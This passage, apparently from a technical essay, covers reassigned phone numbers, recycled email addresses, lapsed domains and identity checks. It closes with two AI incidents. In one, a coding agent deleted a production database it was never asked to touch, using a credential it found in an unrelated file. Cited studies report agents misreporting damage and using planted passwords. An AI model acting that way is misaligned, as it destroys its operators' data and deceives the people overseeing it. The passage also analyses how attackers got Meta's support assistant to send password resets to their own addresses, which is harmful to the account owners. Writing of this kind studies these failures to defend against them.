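- **March 9.** The carrier gives the number to Tom.
- **April 2.** A nurse asks the agent to text Maria her blood test results. The agent finds her record, takes the number from it and sends the results to Tom.

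The nurse was entitled to make the request, and the agent picked the right patient and had permission to text her. But the number had stopped being Maria's in January, through a change at a company the clinic has no dealings with. Tom received her results, but he hadn't asked for anything and gained no authority over the clinic's systems, so this isn't a confused deputy in the strict sense.

**A longer rest period.** With a 90-day rest, the number would have stayed out of use until April 20, and the text would have reached nobody. That gives the clinic a chance to correct Maria's record if the agent reports failed messages and someone follows them up. Otherwise, a longer rest only postpones the mistake. One man told Which? that he got a new number in 2017 and received debt collectors' texts meant for the previous holder every couple of months for about two years.

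Resting numbers before reassigning them also reduces the supply. At 35 million disconnections a year, a 45-day rest keeps about 4 million numbers idle at any time, and an 18-month rest would keep more than 50 million idle. A country with some 860 million numbers in use could sustain that for a while, but ten digits don't provide enough numbers to retire each one for good, as Linux can do with its 64-bit process identifiers. Waiting also doesn't stop a determined person. Lee and Narayanan warn that an abusive ex-partner could keep track of the rest period and claim the number when it ends. They recommend that people leaving a number transfer it to a cheap "parking" service, which keeps it out of circulation for as long as they pay.

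If the agent had queried the database with Maria's number and March 3, 2025 before sending the message, the database would have returned "yes", because the number was disconnected after that date. The agent could then have held the message. The monthly reporting delay does little harm here, because the number is still out of use while the report is pending.

However, the result depends heavily on the date the agent uses. Suppose the clinic moved its records to new software on March 16, 2026, and the software stamped every contact with that day. An agent that used the new date would get "no", because Maria's number was disconnected before then, and would text Tom on the basis of that official answer. The clinic needs to keep the date Maria last confirmed the number separately from the date anyone last edited the record.

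Some changes also never reach the database. If an employer holds the contract for a work phone and passes the phone to the next employee, the subscriber stays the same and the number isn't disconnected. A mistyped number can also get a "no". After a "yes", the clinic still needs another way to reach Maria.

Phone companies are developing a similar check that websites could use for login codes and account recovery. Telefónica's *Check number recycling* gives the example of a company that submits a number and the date a customer signed up, learns that the subscriber has changed, and writes to the customer by post. The common standard, CAMARA's *Number Recycling*, reached version 0.2.0 in September 2025 but is still marked "in progress". Vodafone's *Number Recycling (CAMARA)* offers a UK version for testing only and lists the live address as "coming soon".

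One remedy is to stop using the phone number as proof of identity. If the clinic's patient website used an authenticator app instead of texted codes, Tom couldn't get into Maria's account with her old number. Lee and Narayanan recommend this change, and it is the best remedy for the takeovers they studied. On its own, it wouldn't have prevented the April 2 text, because the agent was using the number as an address and nobody was logging in.

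Limiting what the agent may send would also help. The text could say only that a new message is waiting on the patient website, without naming Maria or the test. Tom would get a puzzling notification, but the results would stay behind a login that doesn't depend on the phone number. Maria wouldn't see them until she next logged in, which could matter if they were urgent. The clinic would also need a way to restore access for patients who lose their authenticator app. Emailing them a link could create the same problem, because some email providers also reassign old addresses.

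## Recycled email addresses and lapsed domains

Some email providers also reassign old addresses, though new ones are not scarce. *Use-After-FreeMail* (Gruss, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) compares this practice to use-after-free, a common software bug.

A running program reserves blocks of memory and releases, or *frees*, them when it has finished. It finds each block through a *pointer*, a variable that holds the block's location. Suppose a program stores a customer's record at location 5000, frees the block too early and keeps the pointer. Other data may then go into location 5000, and the program will read it as the customer's record. An attacker who controls that data can sometimes take over the program.

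Gruss and colleagues argue that the same thing can happen wherever an identifier stays the same while its referent changes without notice. In their model, a holder H stores an identifier I for a resource R:

- before the change, H → I → R
- after the change, H → I → R′

With email, H might be a shopping website, I the address and R the mailbox. The website cannot detect that the address now leads to someone else's mailbox, R′.

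To prevent this, either the identifier I must never lead to R′, or every holder must drop or update I when R goes away. Some programming tools take the second approach by tracking every copy of a pointer and erasing the copies when the program frees the memory block. Nobody can track every copy of an email address, since some are in people's memories. The paper therefore recommends that providers retire old addresses permanently. In 2018 Gmail and the Russian provider Rambler did so, but most of the other large providers did not. Microsoft replied that former users were responsible for updating their accounts elsewhere.

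### How many old addresses are available

Gruss and colleagues collected 607 million email addresses from five leaked databases. They took a random sample of 10,000 addresses from each of the ten largest providers and checked whether anyone could register them. They automated the check by querying sign-up pages, which show immediately whether an address is available.

Weighted by provider size, 33.5% of the addresses were available. The rate was 77% at Lycos, which closed accounts after 30 days without use, 56% at Yahoo, and 2.5% at Yandex, which waited two years. Yahoo makes up nearly half of the estimated total of 169 million.

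The paper describes these addresses as "not valid anymore", which is a little too strong. About 11% of the Gmail addresses were available to register, and Google never reissues addresses, so presumably nobody had ever held them. The researchers suspect that people had typed false or misspelled addresses into websites that didn't check them. An attacker can exploit a never-registered address just as well as a recycled one.

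They also ran two user studies. The larger was a paid online survey of 100 people, of whom 60 said they had a free email address they no longer used. Thirty-six of them shared a total of 108 addresses. Fourteen of those, from 11 people, were available, so the paper counts 11% of users as affected. But the survey didn't establish whether any website still had an account under those addresses. It may also have missed some affected users, since 24 of the 60 didn't share their old addresses.

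The smaller study, which did look for accounts, had 31 participants, mostly from a university environment. Eighteen of them supplied 23 old addresses. Seventeen of the addresses were available, and six of those, each from a different participant, still had accounts on popular websites. These six people were 19% of the participants, with a margin of error of 14 percentage points.

With the six people's permission, the researchers registered the addresses and requested password resets. They found everyone's personal details, such as names, phone numbers and postal addresses, and two people's bank details. They also got into three people's Amazon accounts, where they could have placed orders. Some participants had deleted their old email address because of a database leak, without realising that this left them more exposed.

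### When the whole domain lapses

A provider can retire an address only while it controls the domain, the part after the @. Companies pay for domains for one or more years at a time. If the owner stops paying, there is typically a grace period of up to 45 days, then 30 days for the owner to recover the domain for a higher fee, then 5 more days before the domain is released. After that, anyone can register it and receive mail sent to any address that ever existed there.

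Infoblox, a network security company, observed new registrants taking over about 65,000 expired domains a day in the first half of 2026. Most of these registrations have nothing to do with email accounts, as far as the count can show. But SIDN, which runs the Dutch .nl domain, warns in *Used domain names are valuable* that new registrants can sometimes use password resets to get into the old owner's accounts.

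Gruss and colleagues registered one lapsed domain, datingeurope.net, because it appeared in 83,735 leaked addresses and they wanted to keep it from attackers. They set up a mail server that refused every message. The first connection came within three minutes, and over five days other servers tried to deliver about a million emails to 85,690 addresses. They suspect most were spam, but they had deliberately avoided seeing the contents.

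### Signing in as a former employee

Ayrey, in *Millions of Accounts Vulnerable due to Google’s OAuth Flaw*, described a related attack in January 2025 that doesn't require a password reset. Ayrey, who co-founded the company Truffle Security, bought the domain of a defunct startup and signed in to its former employees' accounts at other companies. The attack works like this:

1. A startup closes and lets its domain, example.com, lapse. Its workspace on the chat service Slack still exists.
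2. A stranger buys example.com, sets it up with Google Workspace (Google's email and office service for organisations) and creates the address jsmith@example.com.
3. The stranger goes to Slack and clicks "Sign in with Google".
4. Google confirms, correctly, that this person holds jsmith@example.com.
5. Slack finds J. Smith's old account under that address and opens it.

The stranger can't read J. Smith's old email, because the new mailbox starts empty. But Ayrey got into accounts at Slack, Notion, Zoom and ChatGPT, and into HR systems that held tax documents and social security numbers. A buyer doesn't need to know the employees' names in advance, because many services let anyone with an address at the domain join the company's workspace and see a list of its members.

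Slack comes close to being a confused deputy in the strict sense, like the website that resets a password for the new holder of a phone number. In both cases, the mistake is in the rule for recognising people.

Google's confirmation in step 4 is an *ID token*, a signed record whose fields are called *claims*. The table shows four claims from the sample token in Google's *OpenID Connect* documentation and what would happen to each if a stranger bought the domain and recreated the address.

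| Claim | Meaning | Value in Google's sample | Value for the stranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| iss | The issuer of the token | Google | Same |
| hd | The organisation's domain ("hosted domain") | example.com | Same |
| email | The user's email address | jsmith@example.com | Same |
| sub | The permanent ID of the Google Account ("subject") | 10769150350006150715113082367 | Different |

A service that checks only hd and email can't distinguish the stranger from J. Smith. It can tell them apart if it also checks the sub it stored when J. Smith first signed in, because Google promises never to change an account's sub or give it to another account.

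### The estimate of 10 million accounts

Ayrey estimated that the flaw exposed more than 10 million accounts:

100,000 domains × 10 employees × 10 services = 10,000,000.

Ayrey got the number of domains by searching Crunchbase, a database of companies, and finding just over 100,000 failed startups whose domains were for sale. The other two numbers are assumptions. Ayrey also says that half of startups use Google Workspace, but the estimate leaves this out. SC Media reports a version that includes this factor and uses 116,000 domains, which comes to 5.8 million.

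Both versions assume that the services identify users by email address and kept the accounts after the startup closed. Ayrey's test shows that several well-known services did both for one startup, but not how common this is. However, an average of 10 employees over a company's lifetime may be too low. The estimate could be several times too high or too low, though even a tenth of it would be a million accounts.

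### The dispute over sub

Ayrey agrees that sub could prevent the attack in theory, but calls it unreliable in practice. His evidence is a quotation from an unnamed engineer at a major tech company, who said that sub changes in about 0.04% of Google logins and that this had affected hundreds of the company's users in the previous week. A service that relied on sub would fail to recognise those users.

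According to SecurityWeek's *Google OAuth Flaw Leads to Account Takeover When Domain Ownership Changes*, Google replied that it had no evidence for this and that `sub` is already the permanent identifier Ayrey was asking for. Google attributed the exposure to startups that close without deleting their accounts at other companies.

Both could be describing the same events. In a Hacker News thread, a user in a discussion with arnarbi pointed out that the sub for a given email address can legitimately appear to change. Google lets a Workspace administrator reuse an employee's former address once it has been removed from that employee's account. If J. Smith becomes J. Jones and a new J. Smith joins the company and is given the old address, Slack will receive a familiar address with an unfamiliar sub, and it would be right not to open the old account. Some or all of the engineer's 0.04% may be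 cases like this, but neither Ayrey nor Google gives a breakdown.

Even if the engineer is right, services don't have to fall back on email addresses. They could ask those 4 users in 10,000 for more proof of identity before reconnecting them to their accounts. That would take staff time and annoy some people, but it seems better than letting in anyone who buys the domain.

Ayrey's argument about hd is stronger. Slack can't use sub to decide whether a newcomer may join a company's workspace, because a real new employee also has a sub that Slack has never seen. Ayrey proposed a permanent ID for the Google Workspace organisation as well as for the user. Slack could then tell when someone joining from example.com belongs to a different organisation from the one that set up the account.

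### What Google has changed

Google closed Ayrey's report as "won't fix" in October 2024. It reopened the report that December, paid Ayrey $1,337 and said it was working on a fix. It later told SecurityWeek that no fix was necessary.

The Hacker News' *Google OAuth Vulnerability* (2025) reports that by January 15, 2025, Google had added a warning telling developers not to use the email address as a unique identifier and to always use the sub claim instead. As of July 2026, Google's list of claims repeated the warning but still included no workspace ID.

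A new Gmail feature gives developers another reason to follow that advice. Since March 31, 2026, people in the United States have been able to change their Gmail address and keep the same account (Reimers, Steier and Strickland, 2026, *Supporting Google Account username change in your app*). The old address stays with the account, so the change doesn't release it to a stranger, and `sub` stays the same.

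A service that identifies people by email address may now fail to recognise a user who has changed their Google address. Google usually keeps sending the old address to services the person already uses. But if the person has withdrawn a service's access and then signs in again, Google sends the new address, and the service may create a second, empty account. Storing the sub identifier solves this problem and also the lapsed-domain problem, in which the same address leads to a different person.

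### A date on the message

Storing `sub` doesn't help when a service sends an email, because the message goes to an address. *The Require-Recipient-Valid-Since Header Field and SMTP Service Extension* (Mills and Kucherawy, 2014), also known as RFC 7293, is a proposed internet standard that describes how to stop delivery if the address has a new owner.

The sender attaches a date t on which it knew that the intended person held the address. The receiving mail server looks up the date a on which the current holder got it. If

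a ≤ t,

the server delivers the message. Otherwise it returns an error. Suppose the clinic had emailed Maria's test results with the date March 3, 2025, and her email provider had given her address to Tom in March 2026. The provider's server would have refused the message, and the clinic would have learned that it needed to contact her another way.

The formal requirement is *continuous ownership*, meaning that since date t, no message to the address could have reached anyone but the person who held it at t. An account that was temporarily suspended can still pass if nobody else received its mail. If it is unknown whether ownership was continuous, the receiving server follows its own policy. Servers ignore the date for addresses such as postmaster, which belong to a role rather than a particular person.

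This is much like the FCC's database of reassigned phone numbers, but the check happens at delivery, against the provider's own records, so there is no monthly reporting delay.

A sender can include the date in two ways. One is an extension to SMTP, the protocol mail servers use to pass messages along. If the next server doesn't support the extension, the message is returned to the sender by default. The other way is a header inside the message, which can pass through servers that don't support the check. The header offers less protection because a receiving server that doesn't recognise it will deliver the message anyway. Mills and Kucherawy therefore forbid senders from using the header unless they know that a server further along will apply it properly.

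Gruss and colleagues found in 2018 that few providers had adopted the proposal, and they saw no sign of it on the mail servers they examined. The proposal also can't stop someone who has bought a lapsed domain, because the buyer runs the receiving server and can accept any message. Even an honest buyer may have no record of who held which address before the sale.

### Checking for expired domains

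The Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository of Python software, checks for lapsed domains itself. Its users publish software that other people install, so an attacker who steals an account can do a lot of damage. PyPI's *Preventing Domain Resurrection Attacks* (2025) reports that an attacker used a lapsed domain against at least one PyPI project in 2022.

PyPI uses a service called Domainr to check the status of each domain in its users' email addresses. If a domain has entered the 30-day recovery period, when no one else can buy it yet, PyPI marks addresses at that domain as unverified and stops sending password resets to them.

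PyPI checks domains every 30 days. The recovery period and the final 5 days add up to 35, so at least one check should fall in that window before the domain is released. PyPI ran a first round of checks in April 2025 and had unverified more than 1,800 addresses by August, about 1,500 of them in one initial batch.

Unlike the dated email, this check doesn't need the mail server operator's cooperation, but it only detects expired domains. PyPI won't notice if a company sells a domain that is still active, or if Yahoo gives one person's old address to another. Accounts active since the start of 2024 also have two-factor authentication, so an attacker who controls the email address would still need the second factor or a successful account recovery. During a recovery, PyPI may ask for evidence from the user's other online accounts, but the attacker may have used the same address to take those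 over. PyPI advises users whose only address is at their own domain to add another from a well-known provider.

### What an agent should store

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its freelancers. J. Smith registers in March with the address jsmith@example.com, and in September the agent receives new bank details from that address. If the agent's notes contain only a name and an email address, it can confirm that the address is the same, but not that J. Smith still controls it.

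When people sign in, the agent's software should store sub together with iss, the issuer of the token. WorkOS, which sells sign-in software, recommends using this pair as the key to a user's record and treating the email address as a detail that can change. The software needs both values because a sub only has to be unique within one issuer, as SlashID, another sign-in company, notes in its account of the OpenID Connect standard. Google and another provider could use the same sub for different people.

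The software can then compare each new sign-in with the record:

| iss and sub | Email address | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The same account | Continue |
| Same | Different | The person has changed address | Continue, and update the address |
| Different | Same | The address has a new holder, or the person has a new account | Keep the old record closed until the person proves who they are |
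| Different | Different | A new person, or an old one with a new account | Start a new record |

Ordinary code should do this before the language model handles the request, because a model that sees a familiar name and address might accept a plausible excuse for the mismatch.

The pair identifies an account, so an agent can't use it to detect that someone else is using J. Smith's unlocked laptop. Some sub values are also deliberately short-lived, as a draft from the OpenID Foundation (2025) describes, and an agent that relied on those would fail to recognize returning freelancers. To decide who belongs to a client company, the agent needs more than hd, such as a list of accounts that someone at the company has approved.

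Many people will write to the agent only by email, which doesn't come with a sub, so the agent can store their address and the date they last confirmed it. (Mills and Kucherawy suggest that personal address books keep a similar date.) The company can also check its contacts' domains for expiry, as PyPI does. These measures are enough for a routine reminder, but not for a change of bank details. Before making such a change, the agent should ask J. Smith to sign in through the company's own website, and the software should compare iss and sub with the values from March.

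## Meta's support assistant and the stolen Instagram accounts

In spring 2026, strangers took over thousands of Instagram accounts. Meta's AI support tool for people locked out of their Instagram accounts had sent password resets to email addresses unconnected to those accounts.

Meta was already testing an AI support assistant on Facebook by December 2025, when it published *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025). It fully launched the assistant on March 19, 2026, promising to resolve account problems "from start to finish", with replies typically in under five seconds (Meta, 2026). The assistant could reset passwords within Facebook and would later do so on Instagram. Meta had also begun offering it to people who couldn't log in to either service, starting with select cases in the US and Canada. These people are hard to serve safely because they have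 usually lost the normal means of proving who they are.

Meta's entry in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to April 17 and its discovery to May 31. It lists 20,225 people affected, including 30 Maine residents. Hackers may have known about the weakness since March, according to 404 Media reporting cited in MacRumors' *Meta AI Support Bot Helped Hackers Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026).

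In the last days of May, instructions spread on the messaging service Telegram and takeovers increased. Krebs on Security (2026) reports that attackers posted pro-Iranian images on the Obama White House account and on the account of the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The attackers also claimed to have taken several short account names with an alleged resale value of more than half a million dollars. Meta announced on June 1 that it had resolved the issue, but some people reported further takeovers after that (Whittaker, 2026, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*).

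### What Meta told the attorneys general

The fullest explanation is in Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of June 5 to Nebraska's attorney general. Its wording matches the passages that Whittaker quotes from the Maine version. A locked-out user could ask the tool, which Meta calls High Touch Support, to email a password reset link. Meta says the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that the bug was in "a separate code path". The system should have compared the address the requester gave with the one on the account and refused if they differed, but it sent the link anyway.

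Meta counted an account as affected if someone had reset its password through the tool, it had no two-factor authentication, and an unauthorised person had probably logged in. Meta describes Nebraska's total of 37 as an upper bound because some of those logins may have come from the owners. If Meta counted the same way everywhere, 20,225 is also an upper bound, and Whittaker's "at least 20,225" should be "at most 20,225". Meta did not know what personal information, if any, the intruders had looked at, but they could have seen direct messages, dates of birth and contact details.

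### The link that nobody checked

Suppose a bakery has the Instagram account @oakstreetbakery, with owner@example.com on record. A password reset by email relies on this chain:

requester → email address → **[unchecked]** → account → reset link

| Link in the chain | What should establish it | During the attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Requester to email address | Only someone who can read the mailbox can use what arrives there | Sound: the attacker did control the address |
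| Email address to account | The address is already on the account's record | **Nobody checked** |
| Account to reset link | The link changes the password of that account only | Sound |

Let E(a) be the set of email addresses on record for account a. If a requester supplies the address e, the system may send a reset link for a to e only when

e ∈ E(a).

For the bakery, E(a) contains only owner@example.com, so a request to send the link to stranger@example.net should fail.

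The attackers' own video suggests a slightly different order of events. As Krebs on Security describes it, the assistant first linked the new address to the account and then sent a one-time code there. Meta doesn't mention any linking. The order affects the repair because once the stranger's address is on the account, it belongs to E(a) and the comparison succeeds. The system therefore has to compare against the addresses that were on record before the conversation began, and require separate proof of ownership before adding a new one.

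### Two-factor authentication

Sources disagree about whether the attackers got into accounts protected by a second factor, such as a code from an authenticator app. Meta says that the new password let them in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said their method had failed on every account with a second factor. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) says in a June 10 correction that attackers targeted such accounts with password resets but did not compromise them.

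Other outlets reported that the protection had failed. MacRumors wrote that the assistant appeared to have bypassed two-factor authentication in some cases, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* described a complete bypass. Tangermann (2026) wrote in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* that changing the email address let the hackers complete the two-factor check themselves. International Business Times UK's *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* (2026) reported that the takeovers never triggered a traditional two-factor challenge.

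Meta's version has better support, because the hackers admitted a limit to their method even though they were showing it off and had reason to exaggerate. Some of the early reports may have treated the emailed recovery code as a second factor, or assumed that a reset password meant a stolen account. An account without two-factor authentication would never have triggered a challenge. Meta's figure of 20,225 isn't evidence for either version, because Meta's definition excluded accounts with two-factor authentication from the count.

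### Naming an account and proving a right to it

It was clear which account the attackers wanted, because the name @oakstreetbakery identifies only one, and the system found it. If Instagram had required a permanent account number that it never reuses, the stranger would have supplied that number, the system would have found the same account, and the link would still have gone to stranger@example.net.

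Account names are public so that people can find each other. Similarly, a shop prints its bank account number on invoices, and customers can use it to pay money in but not to take any out. An account name, however precise, only identifies which account a request is about. The system needs separate evidence that the requester has a right to the account, and it must be something a stranger couldn't copy from the profile page.

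This makes the incident a case of a confused deputy in the strict sense. The stranger had no right to reset the bakery's password or to have anyone else reset it. The support system had the power to reset it, and did so because of a request that named the bakery's account. All of Gallo's conditions hold, including the two later ones.

Instagram's rule was sound and its record could be up to date, but the system didn't check the record before sending the link. This differs from the takeovers through recycled phone numbers and email addresses, where the website's own rule was at fault. Here the bakery's owner still held owner@example.com, so no rest period for old addresses would have helped.

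### An AI failure or a missing check?

404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* presented the takeovers as evidence of the "extreme risk" of handing support to a chatbot. International Business Times UK cites security researchers who called the takeovers a textbook case of *prompt injection*, in which an attacker's text leads a language model to follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's.

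The blogger Willison (2026) thought the incident hardly qualified as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to the whole account recovery process. That seems right, because the strangers asked the tool for reset links, which it existed to send. Judging by Meta's explanation, they didn't have to persuade the model to ignore any instruction.

Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts. A chat message carries no proof of who typed it, and the attacker controls the conversation. The essay therefore places the decision to hand over an account outside the model, as Surapani and colleagues do, and calls the incident "an ordinary engineering gap".

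But the essay also gives a reason to think the AI mattered. A support worker who saw a stranger redirecting a celebrity's recovery email might have sensed something wrong and refused. Companies often rely on this sort of judgment without writing it down as a rule. When an agent replaces the worker, the company loses that judgment, but its software is still designed as if somebody had looked at the request.

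Human support staff might not have protected the accounts much better. In April 2025, attackers impersonated an employee of the British retailer Marks & Spencer and persuaded its IT help desk staff to reset the employee's credentials. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports that the company suspended online clothing and home orders for 46 days and expected to lose about £300 million in operating profit. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that chatbots are as eager to help as human support staff and as easy to trick.

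An automated desk can make the same mistake at any hour, for as many people as ask, whereas at least some human staff would probably have refused or told a supervisor. Meta's count averages about 460 accounts a day between April 17 and May 31, although the true rate probably rose sharply at the end. Stack Overflow points out that somebody could have noticed the same privileged action running repeatedly for unrelated accounts. Meta was already testing a system that might have helped. In March it described an AI that had prevented a takeover by connecting a login from a new location with a changed password and edits to the profile. In its letter, Meta doesn't explain why nothing of this kind caught the resets sooner.

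Meta's annual report of January 2026 had warned investors about "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classifies both that warning and the Instagram takeovers as AI security vulnerabilities. That category covers both a manipulated model and a bug in the code next to it, so the classification doesn't settle which of the two was responsible for the takeovers.

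On the evidence Meta has given, this was a missing authorization check, and the same bug behind an ordinary web form would have let the same people in. Meta's claim that the tool worked properly is still somewhat too favorable, because it is true only of the chat component and the account owners were relying on the whole system. Meta also chose a design that let an unverified person tell the system where to send the link.

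### Repairing the check

Meta says that on the day it discovered the problem, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path and cancelled every outstanding link from it. It made the owners of affected accounts authenticate again to get back in. Meta promised that after relaunching the tool, it would compare the address in each request with the existing account information before starting any reset. It also began reviewing similar recovery processes on its other platforms.

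Stack Overflow illustrates the general fix with two short versions of a function. The first takes an account and a new email address, saves the address and sends a reset link to it. The second also takes the principal and stops with an error unless that principal owns the account. The principal's identity comes from the login session, so nothing typed into the chat can change it.

That works well for someone who is logged in and wants to change their address. Account recovery needs a different check because a locked-out owner has no login session, so control of the address on record has to serve as the proof. The simplest way to require that control is to stop accepting an address from the requester and always send the link to owner@example.com. A stranger could then trigger an unwanted email to the bakery, but could do nothing worse as long as the owner's mailbox is secure.

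Some owners can no longer use that address. If an earlier intruder replaced it, the comparison will reject the owner and accept the intruder. Instagram could also accept addresses that were on the account before the change, but some of those may now belong to other people. Meta's December post mentions two other kinds of evidence, familiar locations and an optional selfie video. A location is easy to fake, and MacRumors reports that attackers used AI to get past the selfie check in some cases.

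*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that help desks verify people without relying on facts an attacker can research, and that they separate the authority to handle a request from the authority to grant access. An Instagram assistant built this way could open a recovery case and collect evidence, while a separate service decided whether to add a new address. That service could notify every address on record and wait a few days for an objection. The delay would be hard on an owner whose account a stranger is already using. In 2026, some owners in that position couldn't recover their accounts through the assistant or reach a person, so a slower process would also need staff for urgent cases.

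The check belongs in the code that sends the link, wherever the evidence comes from, so that every route to a reset passes through it. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reports some developers' claim that Meta at first removed only the "Get Support" button and left the interface behind it open. Meta's letter contradicts this claim, which remains unconfirmed. If the developers were right, anyone who could reach that interface without the button could still have requested a link.

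## PocketOS: a valid volume ID and a deleted production database

On Friday, April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental businesses use for reservations and customer records. Unlike the Instagram account takeovers, this incident involved no attacker, and the agent used the company's own credential on the company's own data.

PocketOS ran its software on Railway, a cloud hosting company. Railway calls a unit of disk storage a *volume* and lets customers keep separate *environments*, such as production (the live system) and staging (a copy for testing). The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives this sequence:

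1. During a routine task in staging, the agent runs into a credential mismatch.
2. It settles on deleting a volume as the fix, though nobody has asked it to delete anything.
3. It looks for an API token, a string that authorizes requests to Railway's programming interface, and finds one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web domains.
4. It sends Railway a volumeDelete request with the token and a volume ID beginning 3d2c42fb.
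5. Railway accepts the token and deletes the volume, which holds the production database.

The deletion took nine seconds. The next morning, customers arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

### What the ID referred to

The ID was exact. It belonged to one volume, Railway had not reassigned it, and Railway's system deleted the volume that had it. The error was in what the agent took the ID to mean:

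- the agent's assumption: 3d2c42fb → storage for staging only
- Railway's record: 3d2c42fb → storage that holds the production database

A unique ID ensures that Railway finds exactly one volume, but the agent can still be wrong about what is on it.

Neither Crane nor Railway says where the agent got the ID. The agent may have mistaken the production volume's ID for staging's, or both environments may have used the same ID. Railway's *Manage Volumes with the Public API* distinguishes a volume from a *volume instance*, which is the volume in one environment. In the support thread *environmentId required input for volumeCreate but failing silently*, mattijsdp quotes a rule that leaving out the environment creates instances in all of them. If PocketOS's volume had instances in both environments, the agent had the right ID for staging, but that ID also covered production.

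People make this kind of mistake too. Eleven days earlier, in *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) told Railway about a database that wouldn't start because two volumes were attached at the same place. The customer used the same volumeDelete request to delete one of them, which held the production data. Railway's command-line help advises using IDs when volume names might collide. This helps distinguish the volumes, but the customer had used an ID and still didn't know which volume held the data.

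Most tests of agents' tool calls would miss such an error if they checked only that the ID exists. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) describes a test environment built to expose this kind of error. Its staff list includes two people called Sarah, its server list mixes production with staging, and every ID in the scenarios is real, so no call fails because a lookup finds nothing.

### The agent's explanation

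Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume ID. It then listed the rules it had broken. Crane calls this reply a confession and treats it as "the agent on the record".

The agent's explanation is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. A language model asked to explain an action generates a plausible account from the conversation, which by then included the damage and an unhappy user. It would probably have produced a similar account whatever had caused the deletion. The explanation also applies one of the rules it cites beyond its wording, since that rule prohibits destructive *git* commands (git is a program for tracking changes to code) and doesn't mention storage volumes.

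Parts of the explanation can be checked. A log of the agent's tool calls would show whether it looked up the volume before deleting it, and where the ID first appeared. The remark about a shared ID is a good lead because Railway's records could confirm it.

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, ran thousands of trials of small open models working on databases and scored the damage only by comparing each database before and after. In trials that caused damage, at least 4% of the agents' reports missed or denied the change.

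### What the token could do

Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane writes that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", able to do anything. Abdelwahab replies for Railway, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that narrower tokens existed and that this one was the broadest kind, with access to the whole account. But he concedes that the page for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious and that the easiest way to create one gave it too much access.

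Railway's *Public API* documentation lists these kinds:

| Token | What it reaches |
|---|---|
| Account | Everything the user can access |
| Workspace | One workspace, such as a team's projects |
| Project | One environment in one project |

Railway is right that a token could be limited to one environment. Project tokens existed about two years earlier, when pascal reported in *api key with restricted scope* being unable to get one to work. The reply suggested using an account token instead, which supports Crane's complaint about how Railway steered its customers.

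Crane is right about operations, because none of the three kinds of token is limited to particular actions. The token was for managing the domains of PocketOS's services, presumably the live ones. The narrowest token for that job would have been a project token for production, and nothing in the documentation suggests that such a token couldn't delete a production volume. So using the narrowest token available might not have saved the database.

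Limiting the token by type of resource would have prevented the deletion. Akamai, another hosting company, requires a token with the scope volumes:read_write to delete a volume, according to its *Delete a volume* documentation. A token for domains alone would lack that scope, so the request would fail regardless of how the agent interpreted the ID.

Limiting an agent's actions works less well when its job includes the dangerous action. Kaya and colleagues ran a scripted staging cleanup against production on three databases, using an account that could change data but not delete whole tables. The restriction didn't stop any of the three cleanups, because the account was allowed to delete rows in both environments. It did help on Valkey, where the researchers had put production data in the location that every connection opens first. Agents with full permissions emptied production there 23 times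 with a command meant for staging, and the restricted account couldn't run that command. For ordinary cleanup work, a token that reaches only staging is the better limit.

A narrow token limits an agent only if the agent uses no other credential. PocketOS's agent went looking for a token other than the one it was given. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in a database table, and one model, Qwen3.5-9B, used the password in 20 of the 70 trials in which it read it. A company therefore has to give the agent a narrow token and also keep broad tokens out of any file the agent can read.

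Crane was entitled to delete the volume, so this isn't a confused deputy in the strict sense. It is closer to Gallo's case of the right token for the wrong request, since a token for domains authorized a deletion during a staging task. According to the post, PocketOS would never have stored the token if Crane had known what it could do. Railway has promised to make each token's level of access clearer and now tells developers to choose the narrowest token that does the job. Clearer labels might well have kept this token out of the file, but they don't help with tokens that people created earlier and forgot.

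### The backups

Crane reported that the backups were lost with the database because Railway stored them in the same volume. PocketOS restored its service from the most recent backup it could recover, which was three months old.

According to Abdelwahab, Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer. The deletion had spread to the records of the volume's ordinary backups, so they looked unavailable in the dashboard. Railway recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's April 27 announcement. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives the recovery time as two days.

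The two accounts are mostly compatible because they are about different backups. Crane was describing the ones a customer can see and restore. Wiping a volume deletes all of these, which Railway's *Backups* page lists as a known limitation. On another page, Railway explains that these backups protect against mistakes in the data but not against deletion of the volume, and recommends *logical dumps*, which are exports of a database's contents that a customer can store elsewhere.

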